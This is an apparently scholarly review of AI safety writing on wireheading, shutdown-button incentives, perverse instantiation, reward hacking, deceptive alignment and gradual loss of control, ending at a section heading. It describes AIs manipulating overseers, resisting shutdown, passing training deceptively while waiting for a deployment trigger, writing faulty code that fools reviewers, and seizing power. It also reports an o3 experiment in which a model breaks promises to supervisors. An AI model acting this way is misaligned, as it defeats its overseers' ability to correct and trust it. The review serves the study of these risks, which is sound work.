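Hibbard replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent need not delude itself if its utility depends on its model of the world rather than on its observations. Such an agent could see that a delusion box would change its observations but not the world. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argued that an agent without one would have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

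This is a good answer to the delusion box, and it is close to Omohundro's answer, but it does less to protect human judges. If the utility function counts satisfied people in the world, the agent can increase its utility by making real people easier to satisfy. Hibbard admitted this flaw in his own earlier designs.

### Learning what people value

Daniel Dewey made the general version of the argument in 2011. He held that reinforcement learning, used in the real world, can only produce agents that maximize expected reward. Such an agent pursues the reward itself rather than the results people give it for, such as clean floors or cured patients, so a powerful one will often work against those people. Dewey's argument does not depend on the agent choosing any particular trick, because a person's approval has no more value to it than any other source of reward.

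Ten years later, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) were still working on this problem. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, they reviewed the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek power over people to control their own rewards. They then designed a variant that, under a formal assumption, eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward.

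Dewey's remedy was a *value learner*, an agent that starts without knowing its utility function and tries to learn it. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. If a person's approval is only evidence about what to value, the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The remedy works only if the designers define the evidence well. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagined an agent that must maximize everyone's internal satisfaction and is uncertain what satisfies them. The programmers think that if it does something alarming, they can correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. But the agent has no doubts about its formula, which the programmers got wrong. It tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, and it resists anyone who tries to turn it off.

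An agent that learns its values from people may also have a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agent would have this reason. Suppose an AI must do whichever of two jobs its overseer prefers, and expects to score 9 on the easy job and 4 on the hard one. If it can word the question so that the overseer chooses the easy job instead of the hard one, it gains 5 points. The overseer would still give the answer, and the AI would faithfully carry it out. Armstrong also described an agent that avoids the problem because it is indifferent to which values it ends up with.

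### The shutdown button

The idea of indifference goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which considered a cruder kind of control: a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest sign of defection. To defect, the AI would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligence, and proposed making it indifferent to the explosion.

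Soares and colleagues examined the same incentive in a simpler setting, where an AI has a shutdown button. The AI acts, its programmers decide whether to press the button, and the AI acts again. It gets one reward if the programmers don't press the button and another if they do and it shuts down.

Suppose it earns 10 for running and 3 for shutting down, and the probability of a press is *p*. Its expected utility is

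10(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 10 − 7*p*

The AI gains from anything that makes a press less likely. Suppose that when it simply does its work, running is worth 10 to it, a press is worth 3, and the probability of a press, *p*, is 0.5. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If it spends some effort convincing the programmers that nothing is wrong, the value of running falls to 9 but *p* falls to 0.1, so misleading them raises its expected value to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4.

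If running is instead worth 3 and shutting down 10, the expected utility is 3 + 7*p*, so the AI gains from making a press more likely. Soares and colleagues pointed out that if the AI can't reach the button, it might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it. In both cases, the AI's expected utility depends on what the programmers believe, so it has a reason to mislead them.

Soares and colleagues acknowledged that the AI also has honest ways to prevent a press. It might take care to build every new subsystem so that people can correct it, which might give the programmers good reason to feel reassured. Under this calculation, the AI chooses whatever moves *p* in the right direction most efficiently, whether or not it is honest.

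A reward for shutting down set between the two extremes would help. Suppose running is worth 10, and by giving up 1 of that value the AI can lower *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The AI then gains by preventing a press only if shutting down is worth less than 7.75, and by causing one only if it is worth more than 10.25. Any reward between those values removes both motives. But if influencing the programmers means giving up only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The reward therefore has to be set more precisely when the programmers are easier to mislead.

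Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing deception, but thought this would lead the AI to search for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that did not meet its definition of "deception." Even if the search failed, they saw something wrong with building a machine that looks for ways to harm its makers. If a toaster design burns the bread, they wrote, nobody should fix it by adding a refrigerating element.

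### Why indifference was not enough

The proposal they examined most closely was a version of Armstrong's indifference. It adds a correction to the payment for shutting down, so that the AI always expects the same amount whether or not somebody presses the button. If *U*ₙ is its utility for normal work and *U*ₛ its utility for shutting down, the correction for an action *a* is

*f*(*a*) = E(*U*ₙ | no press, *a*) − E(*U*ₛ | press, *a*)

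In the example with 10 and 3, the correction is 7. It changes with the AI's prospects, because if it stayed fixed, an AI that won a lottery would gain a new reason to avoid shutdown. With the correction in place, the AI won't accept any loss in its normal work to make a button press more or less likely. If somebody presses the button, the AI shuts down.

But the AI also won't accept any loss to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues described an AI that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop safely when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort. The correction compensates the AI for anything it loses if the button is pressed, so the AI skips that effort, however dangerous the result.

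The AI may also try to manage the news, acting as though pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. The correction makes tails worth 10 too, so the AI builds the arm.

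By the same reasoning, a method meant to remove the AI's motive for manipulating its overseers could create one. Suppose the programmers tend to shut the AI down just after something it considers very good news. It then has an incentive to modify the programmers so that they stop doing this.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the news problem, but the problem with the building machines seemed harder. They also doubted that shutting down would be easy to define for an AI halfway through constructing a building. They concluded that the problem was still open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization altogether.

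Goldstein (2024) is more hopeful about part of this problem and, in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building AIs that want to shut down. Such an AI would press its own off button if it could reach it, and if it escaped human control, it would shut down without harming people. Goldstein accepts that it could have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down but considers this "not so serious." That seems plausible when the AI can reach the button, because it would have no need to alarm anyone into doing so.

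*Corrigibility* meets the tests for an early warning better than the other texts about manipulation. It appeared in January 2015, and its main subject is the motive to mislead programmers. Soares and colleagues also specified that the problem arises only once an AI has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown button or manipulating people.

### Work that merely looks good

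Many researchers now worry about a more ordinary problem, that an AI's everyday work will look good to a grader when it isn't. Mathematically, this is close to the shutdown button problem. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains that the 2015 results follow directly from expected utility maximization and don't depend on anything special about shutdown. A bad grade could therefore take the place of the button press in the mathematics.

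Consider again the AI that writes software, and suppose it earns 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 otherwise. When it tries to write sound software, it succeeds 60% of the time. The reviewer approves 90% of sound software and 10% of software that is visibly broken, so an honest attempt is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The AI could instead write software that runs well when the reviewer tries it but fails in rare cases. If he approves such software 80% of the time, writing it is the better choice for the AI, which doesn't have to interfere with his brain, his job or the database. A system that learns by trial and error could arrive at this policy without having any model of the reviewer, because the policy earned more approval.

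Dewey's argument covers this case, since the AI seeks approval rather than the sound software that approval is supposed to indicate. Omohundro's human examples are also close, because a student who copies an assignment hands in work that looks fine. Eurisko's self-crediting rule is perhaps the nearest precedent in a real program. But the most vivid early examples of manipulated people involve an AI that can staff its own control room or rewrite a brain, so a reader could easily have thought that only a superintelligence would manipulate its evaluators.

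Overseers can also do more about the ordinary version. If the reviewer tests the software more thoroughly and approves the faulty kind only half the time, the honest attempt becomes the better choice. The same happens if the AI improves enough to succeed 95% of the time, which makes honest work worth 0.86. But a more capable AI could also make faulty software more convincing, so greater ability doesn't necessarily favor honest work. A reviewer who has approved faulty software may also find out when it crashes, while he still has the authority to change the AI.

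## Paperclips and smiling faces: when conspicuous failures were supposed to appear

In the best-known scenarios in the early literature, nobody reviews the system's behavior, and in several nobody tests it either. An AI turns the Earth into paperclips, or a rescue device blows up the woman its owner wants to save. These failures are conspicuous, and they are the critics' best evidence. Anyone who knew the field only through them could reasonably have expected dangerous AIs to do bizarre things openly. Whether the writers expected this depends on when the bizarre behavior appears in their scenarios and whether anyone could still correct the AI by then.

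### Prime numbers and paperclips

One early version appears in the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), where Yudkowsky imagined a skeptic attacking a one-paragraph definition of friendliness. The skeptic describes an AI whose makers ask it to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way.

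Yudkowsky presented this story as a skeptic's objection, not as his own forecast. He answered that it shocks people because everyone who hears it, including the skeptic, knows that the AI is behaving badly. He inferred that people must have some complicated inner machinery for judging such things, and that if programmers could build an AI that fully understood it, they might not have to compromise on the design. He also promised to argue later that such stories, which resemble a contract with the Devil, mostly come from imagining machines as people. He came much closer to describing hidden failure a few pages earlier, when he warned against safety methods that depend on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they might work very well in the short term and fail utterly in the long term.

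*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper that Bostrom called a "cartoonish sketch," uses paperclips twice. The first example illustrates that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal." The second illustrates the risk that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

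This gives critics a fair amount of support. If the AI resists attempts to change its goal, somebody has presumably noticed that the goal is wrong. The paper also never mentions testing or explains how a team could get so far without realizing that its AI's only goal was to make paperclips.

But the AI in both passages is already a superintelligence. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and the first superintelligence could quite possibly thwart anyone who tried to stop it. Its developers would then have little time to watch it misbehave. He advised getting the top goal right at the start, which suggests he did not expect a chance to fix it later.

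Immediately after the paperclip factories, Bostrom described a subtler result of the same kind of mistake. The superintelligence might create a "false utopia," a world that people today would judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Overseers who saw it coming might well approve, because their own idea of a good future would be mistaken.

### The burning building

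*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the Outcome Pump, a device containing a time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and does not understand English. Its user, who is in a wheelchair, wants to save their elderly mother from a burning building. The user identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

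The pump has this effect because it changes the odds of events. Suppose a rescue by firefighters starts out 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion throws her much farther, so the pump might keep that future 100,000 times as often as the one with the rescue. The explosion then becomes ten times as likely as the rescue.

Unlike the paperclip paper, the essay gives people a way to object. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and almost always resets any future in which the user presses it. The button should rule out anything too upsetting, but as the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it.

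Yudkowsky mentions in passing that the user can't remember ever having pressed the button. The pump would have erased nearly every future that contained a press, so the lack of presses doesn't show that the user was always satisfied. The user may sometimes have been unable to press. This is close to evaluator manipulation, although the pump contains no model of an evaluator.

Yudkowsky instead argued that a list of exceptions can never be long enough. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. He concluded that a genie is safe only if it shares all of its user's values.

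The essay describes a single emergency and has no testing stage. A reader raised this in the comments, arguing that engineers adjust a technology at every stage of development and would not end up with a device like the pump. Yudkowsky replied that trial and error would not be enough once the genie became more powerful than its users, because "what appeared to work in the former context won't work in the latter." This is the same idea as in the smiling-faces argument, but here it appears only in the comments.

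Matthew Barnett and others later disagreed about what *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* implied for AI. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that its example is not about an AI. He wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are, which affects how hard it is to make a superintelligence want the right things, but not whether it could understand them.

### Squid in the cake

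Other writers did use the Outcome Pump as a picture of AI. *value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling for general readers, explains that an advanced AI would be more like the pump than like a super-butler. A mind that did not evolve alongside people would lack their common sense, so it "wouldn't know what not to do." Someone who asked it for a cake would have to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. This retelling gives critics a stronger argument than the paperclips do, because the lack of common sense would show up early.

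An AI like this would fail its first test in a kitchen. Even if it misunderstood only one request in twenty this badly, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through a hundred requests without an absurd mistake. A reader who took this account seriously should have expected many ridiculous failures long before any catastrophe, and should have been reassured when those failures didn't happen.

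Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) has a similar problem. They compared a superintelligence to an enormously powerful "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values. They discussed giving an AI the right goals before it improves itself beyond human control, so they placed the disaster after that point. But the AI's literal-mindedness would presumably be visible while it was still weak.

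These texts combine two explanations of why an AI might do something terrible. It may not know what people want, or it may know and not care. Ignorance is much harder to hide than indifference, because an AI needs to know what people want in order to imitate a safe system. Where an early text attributes the failure to ignorance, the critics are right that it describes a system that would misbehave visibly.

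### The order of chapter 8

*Superintelligence* describes the most flagrant outcomes. Bostrom uses *perverse instantiation* to mean satisfying a goal as stated in a way its programmers would reject. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. He uses *infrastructure profusion* to mean turning everything within reach into equipment for some goal. His examples include a paperclip AI and an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, so the story that Yudkowsky had attributed to skeptics was now part of the case for worrying about AI.

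Bostrom introduced both the paperclip and smiling-face scenarios as "malignant" failures, which leave no opportunity to try again. He said that only a project that had already got a great many things right could cause one, because a weak system does limited damage when it malfunctions. He also allowed that the AI may understand that its programmers did not intend the outcome. It might even find out what they did intend, so that it could pretend to care about it until it had a decisive strategic advantage. His discussion of perverse instantiation therefore also explains why nobody saw the flaw.

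In the edition with an afterword, chapter 8 begins on page 140. The treacherous turn starts on page 142, perverse instantiation on 146, and infrastructure profusion on 149. Mind crime, which concerns harm to conscious minds that an AI simulates, starts on 153, and the next chapter on 155. Bostrom spent about four pages on why the flaw stays hidden and nine on what happens afterwards, but in this chapter he explained why tests would miss the flaw before he described any of the flagrant outcomes. Page counts are also a crude measure, since he used the treacherous turn again against several proposals in the next chapter.

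| Scenario | Is there a testing stage? | Can people still intervene when it goes wrong? | Does the flaw show beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (2001) | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Paperclip maximizer (2003) | No | Probably not | Not stated |
| Burning building (2007) | Only in the comments | The user has a button but dies before pressing it | No |
| Smiling faces (2008) | Yes | No | No |
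| Perverse instantiation (2014) | Yes, a few pages earlier | No | No, if the AI pretends |

None of these AIs or devices fails conspicuously while its makers are testing it. The smiling faces and the perverse instantiations appear after people have lost control, and both texts explain why the earlier tests went well. The paperclip paper also places the disaster after the loss of control but doesn't describe what came before. The Riemann story covers neither when control is lost nor what came before.

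A text that doesn't address when failures would appear neither predicts visible misbehavior nor warns of hidden failure. Defenders who cite the paperclip maximizer as an early warning about testing are reading later arguments into it.

### What a careful reader took from the book

Readers of *Superintelligence* did not always take note of the treacherous turn. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book very favorably and complained that the media often mischaracterized it. Newspaper and magazine writers claimed to debunk Bostrom's prominent admirers, such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk, by pointing out how limited existing AI was. Brundage replied that highly intelligent AI might be decades away, but that the safety problem was hard enough to justify research now. This misunderstanding was about dates, not paperclips, so it is little evidence of whether people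 expected failures to be visible.

In his own summary of chapter 8, Brundage compared a superintelligence to a genie that does what people asked for rather than what they wish they had asked for. He added an example from Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" entombs them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. He did not mention the treacherous turn.

Danaher, writing in the same year, treated the treacherous turn as essential to Bostrom's case. Brundage's review is only four pages long, and much of it is about how quickly AI might improve, so he may have run out of room for it. Still, he knew the subject and admired the book, and he chose to repeat the genie example. If a reader like him could summarize the chapter this way, it is easy to see how people who read only summaries came to think that the field was predicting blatant failures.

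### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore thought these conspicuous failures made no sense at any stage of an AI's development. In 2012 he argued that a machine too confused to tell giving people pleasure from putting them all on dopamine drips would also fail to understand that a million amps would fry its circuits. If it had been this confused throughout its development, he wrote, "it would never have become powerful in the first place."

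This directly challenges the idea that an AI could fail conspicuously at the end but not at the beginning. It works well against the AI that would put squid in a cake.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) made the more ambitious argument that any intelligent system will know its own reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts may be vague, its probabilities may contain errors, and it may have to cut a search short. If its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from their design error, it should treat this as evidence that its reasoning has gone astray. Loosemore wrote that the scenario is meaningful only if the AI answers "I don't care."

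He called the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility," and blamed it on a design in which an AI reasons by logic from explicit statements of its goals. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints influence each other until they settle on an answer, as he thought happens in the human brain. He observed that nobody had built a working general intelligence of the first kind, while about seven billion human brains were working examples of the second. He predicted that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction in itself and redesign itself to be safe.

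But a system can answer "I don't care" without contradicting itself. If its programmers say that the drip won't produce what its goal measures, a fallible system should listen, because it could be wrong about that. Here, though, they are telling it that they meant to give it a different goal, and it can believe them without adopting that goal. Yudkowsky had already made this reply to Hibbard, and Bensinger made it to Loosemore in a 2013 essay.

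Loosemore has a better point about checking. Yudkowsky had agreed that an AI should compare its plans with its programmers' intentions, but he feared it would rewire their brains before asking them. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check with its programmers before acting would do that. A rule against acting without approval differs from a goal of getting as much approval as possible, and it would forbid the rewiring too. The rule would be hard to write, though, because even asking a question is an action. The programmers would have to allow some actions without approval and define which ones are harmless.

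Anyone who defends the dopamine drip scenario with this reply to Loosemore also has to expect good test results first, because an AI that understands what people mean has no reason to do anything absurd in front of people who can shut it down. Loosemore quoted Yudkowsky's statement that the smiling-faces AI "appears to work fine during development," but he discussed only whether the scenario's ending was coherent, not the period before it.

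### A concession in 2015

Kaj Sotala, who had himself argued for the institute's position, accepted much of Loosemore's criticism in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (November 2015). He agreed that an AI with such a literal understanding of human goals "would already have failed its tests way earlier," and he called many of the standard thought experiments misleading for this reason. He still thought them useful for laypeople who suppose that programmers could just hard-code Asimov's laws.

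Sotala thought that Muehlhauser and Helm had conflated two claims. One is that an AI can be dangerous merely because it is indifferent to some of the things people care about. The other is that getting an AI to care about human values is extremely difficult even for people who try hard. He thought their paper supported only the first claim.

He then defended a weaker form of the second claim by appealing to the possibility of hidden failure. He described someone without emotional empathy who believed until fairly late in life that people cry deliberately, to win sympathy, but who was still socially successful and even charismatic. If a person can behave correctly with such a mistaken picture of others, an AI's correct behavior may not show that it has the right values.

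Sotala also suggested that many people behave decently only because others can hold them to account. An AI might similarly learn that certain actions, including certain answers to questions about its values, are the best policy while it has only human-level intelligence. It might abandon them as it gains power.

This is the kind of revision that matters to critics, because Sotala stopped treating the literal-minded AI as a realistic danger and instead emphasized an AI that behaves well in testing. But he did so before 2016, and his reasons were Loosemore's argument and some early results with learning systems. Algorithms given simple tasks, such as judging whether English sentences were valid, had built up a rich internal picture of the world as a side effect. This made him doubt that complex human concepts would be so hard for a machine to learn.

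Sotala also lowered his estimate of the danger. He had once thought humanity's brightest minds would very likely fail even with the utmost care, but he now thought they would probably succeed if they took the problem seriously.

### The paperclip maximizer that gives no sign

In March 2016, three months after the early period ends, Yudkowsky combined the paperclip example with the warning about deception. He was arguing with the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that AI was much of a threat, and asked him which of four statements he denied. The second makes the familiar point that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate people but can make paperclips out of their atoms. It adds that paperclip maximizers would also want to persuade their programmers that they are friendly and to hide their real thoughts, and that they would "give no sign of value disalignment until they've achieved near-certainty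 of victory."

Caplan replied only "Agree" to this statement, but he objected to other parts of the argument. He saw no reason to expect AI to improve very rapidly, and he thought AIs' not being automatically nice was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is. He expected dangerous AIs mainly because governments would build them on purpose. A commenter pointed out that the second statement seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident.

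The exchange is too late to count as an early warning, and it can't show what Bostrom had in mind in 2003. But Yudkowsky presented the pretense as a standard part of the argument, and he had described the same pattern to Hibbard thirteen years earlier, with mannequins instead of paperclips. He evidently did not expect a paperclip maximizer to alarm its programmers in the laboratory.

In a comment below Caplan's post, Yudkowsky also described an outcome that would count against his views. He imagined an AI that could pass for human in an unrestricted one-hour conversation that tested every ability such a conversation can test. He would be "pretty shocked" if life as people know it were still going on two years later. He would be surprised to see such an AI at all before the end of the world, because he thought it would have to be superhuman to pass.

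He therefore expected the conspicuous failure to come very soon after AI reached that level. Living alongside such systems for years without a catastrophe would be evidence against his view of how quickly one follows, but good behavior during testing would not, because he expected even a paperclip maximizer to behave well then.

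## How later accounts of subtle failure compare with the early ones

Three months after Yudkowsky's argument with Caplan, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems with no paperclip example and little about superintelligence. They wrote that public discussion had mostly highlighted extreme cases, and cited Bostrom's book for the example of a superintelligent AI with the wrong objective. They thought it more productive to look at the learning systems people were already building. Their main example is a robot that cleans an office.

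### Gaming the measure

*Reward hacking* happens when an AI finds an easy way to score well that defeats the designer's purpose. A cleaning robot can close its eyes if it earns reward for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it earns reward for cleaning them up. A designer might notice that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot then has a reason to pour bleach down the drain.

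Omohundro's counterfeit utility and Eurisko's self-crediting rule are clear early cases of the same mechanism. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments with more realistic versions of the delusion box, but they treated reward hacking as an ordinary engineering problem. Learning systems were already exploiting glitches to win video games. An algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type makes those ads more popular still, whatever their merit. A company can often catch a fault like this in testing or fix it after losing some money, but the fault may also go unnoticed inside a larger system.

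The paper also has a better real example than the tank story of a failure caused by a change in context. Some of its authors had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and found that they did very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They warned that a safety check that relies on a trained system may fail silently when the data is unfamiliar. A speech recognizer has no plans or goals in the world, so this kind of hidden failure can occur in a much simpler AI than the smiling faces example requires.

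"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions deception once, in discussing "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers could leave in a system on purpose so they can stop the AI if it exploits one. Amodei and colleagues noted that a capable enough AI might see through a trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. That is deceptive compliance, but the rest of the paper doesn't depend on it.

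### Work that costs too much to check

A user who spent hours inspecting the office would judge the robot's work accurately, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible.

Suppose a user carefully inspects one room in ten, and a cleaning robot learns only from those inspections. Sweeping dirt under the rug never earns a reward, but the robot learns slowly because it gets feedback on so few rooms. Amodei and colleagues wanted it to learn from the other nine rooms too, by finding easily observed signals that predict the result of a careful inspection. Hidden dirt would make those signals misleading, so a robot trained this way should avoid hiding it.

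This helps only if a careful inspection would find the fault. Christiano, one of the six authors, had already described a harder case on his blog. The surviving copies of the posts are undated, but the 2016 paper cites the blog with a 2015 date and credits it with inspiring parts of the paper. *Scalable AI control* describes a user who rewards an AI by pressing a button. If the AI is a world-class party planner, the user can't judge its plans well, so it has to offer a plan that looks good to the user rather than one that is good. Christiano listed as a separate danger that the AI might manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get more reward.

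The party plan is an early and quite exact description of plausible but poor work. The failure it describes doesn't require a plot, a change of situation or an AI that can rewrite brains. Christiano thought rewarding an AI with a button would be fine for the systems of the time but would get worse as they improved.

Similar complaints about current systems concern AIs less capable than Christiano's planner, which is better at its job than the user. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes AIs that seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. It mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that AIs routinely write the expected test answers into their programs and play down problems. These AIs can get away with work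 that an expert with enough time might well reject.

### Goals that training produces

In most early scenarios, programmers choose the AI's goal or the examples that define it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if training produces a goal that nobody chose. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on some objective. The trained network may itself search for ways to reach a goal. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, and its goal may differ from the training objective.

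For example, programmers reward an AI for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The AI might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until the doors are blue. If it learned to seek red things, this is a context-change failure, but the programmers wrote down exactly the objective they wanted.

The idea is older than the vocabulary. In 2006, Yudkowsky argued that several rules can fit the same examples of smiles. Christiano applied a similar point to whole agents in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He considered a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and judges them only by their behavior. He wrote that agents that won approval in test cases need not do so in general, "any more than humans are ..." He thought people were unlikely to build an AI that way. Modern training gradually adjusts one network instead of searching through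 many, but people still know little about what is inside the network, which is what worried him about the search.

The larger step in the 2019 paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which the AI performs well in training in order to keep its goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated it with a robot on a small grid. The robot goes through two training episodes and three more after training. The programmers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B during training, the learning algorithm changes its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its goal and can reach B in all three later episodes. With a thousand later episodes, pretending would get it a thousand visits to B instead of one.

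This is deceptive compliance with a learning algorithm doing the correcting, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that its most extreme form could lead to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They gave three conditions for it:

- The AI has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
- It can tell that something is selecting it to achieve an objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
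- It expects the threat of being changed to go away eventually.

These conditions are much more exact than the 2010 warning by Yudkowsky and colleagues that many designs might mimic benevolence. Hubinger and colleagues thought even a fairly modest AI might meet the second condition, because any information about the objective improves its score. The third condition probably requires some abstract reasoning, or a prior belief that things change.

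An AI that cannot tell training from deployment is in a weaker position. In the grid example, Hubinger and colleagues found that such an AI does best by going to B at random, somewhat more than half the time. Its chance of getting through both training episodes without going to B would then be less than one in five, so attentive overseers would probably catch it. But the researchers doubted that developers could remove every difference between the two stages. An AI could wait for something that nobody could fake in training, such as the factors of a number too large for existing computers to factor.

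The later writers did not claim that training usually ends in deception. One reason to doubt that it does is that looking for chances to defect takes computation that an AI with the right goal could spend on its work. Goertzel had a similar reason for thinking that young AIs would hold human values sincerely. But once an AI does whatever scores well, its goal no longer affects its score, so training does little to correct the goal. Correcting a clumsy attempt to defect might also improve the AI's planning without changing its goal.

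Christiano's early posts mostly set this danger aside. He assumed in *Problem*, a post on reinforcement learning, that a learner maximizes its reward in each episode separately, so it would never give up reward now to protect a later plan. He used that assumption in *Challenges for safe AI from RL* to design a trap. Overseers would sometimes give an AI an unfair advantage in an argument and have it defend an obviously false claim. If the AI won, the overseers would learn how it could fool them, with little harm done, but a deceptively aligned AI would have good reason to lose on purpose.

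*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what researchers now look for. The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

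The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of changing the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't detect it as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The term covers models that want approval for its own sake as well as models that use approval to protect a secret long-term goal, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the first kind. Reasoning of the form "seek approval only while it serves my real goal" would go unused during training and might gradually disappear. The late o3 version also often stated its choice in its written reasoning, where overseers could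 read it.

### Losing control by degrees

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), published a few months before the paper on deceptive alignment, described how people might lose control of the future without noticing when it happened. He thought the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise was probably wrong, and offered two scenarios instead. He added that none of his concerns was new.

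In the first story, machine learning makes people far better at achieving whatever they can measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice and improve the measures. Later the system becomes too complex for them to correct, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

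No AI in this story has to plot against anyone, though trial and error keeps producing better ways to mislead people. Christiano wrote in a comment that developers could probably build AIs that avoid killing people, for instance by having them do only things that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. When things had gone wrong, the videos would "still look fine," which makes this failure very different from the earlier example of paperclip factories. He thought discussions of AI safety spent too much effort on finding an objective that stops an AI from killing everyone, which he didn't consider the important part of choosing an objective.

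The idea of gradual decline without any plot by an AI has early counterparts. In 2003, Bostrom described a false utopia, a future that looks good but has lost something essential. He had also used the word "whimper" for a future that loses most of its potential without any single disaster. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), Christiano predicted that human values would not be the only values shaping the future. He had also worried on his blog that the best AIs might pursue simple proxies for what people really want. The 2019 post extends that worry from one user to companies, police forces and legislatures, and explains why each of them would look successful for some time.

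The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) also predicts that AI will gradually change many parts of society at once. It is weaker evidence, because its author kept revising it until 2019 and because slow progress doesn't imply a failure that nobody notices.

Christiano's second story is closer to Bostrom's account. Training may produce systems that seek influence, and these will score well because scoring well helps them gain it. If overseers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy. Some systems fail openly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. But if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Then a war or natural disaster sets off many failures at once, and the AIs gain more from the collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

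One commenter objected that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. Another replied that these AIs might expect people to take their influence back, or hope to seize resources in the chaos. The objection is good, because Christiano's story needs enough AIs to turn at about the same time, and he didn't explain in detail why they would.

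The slow decline may not last long either. When a commenter complained that the post hid the violence, Christiano agreed that AIs would probably take over by force soon after the events of the first story, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the quiet period because people could still do something then.

### Deceit without a deceptive thought

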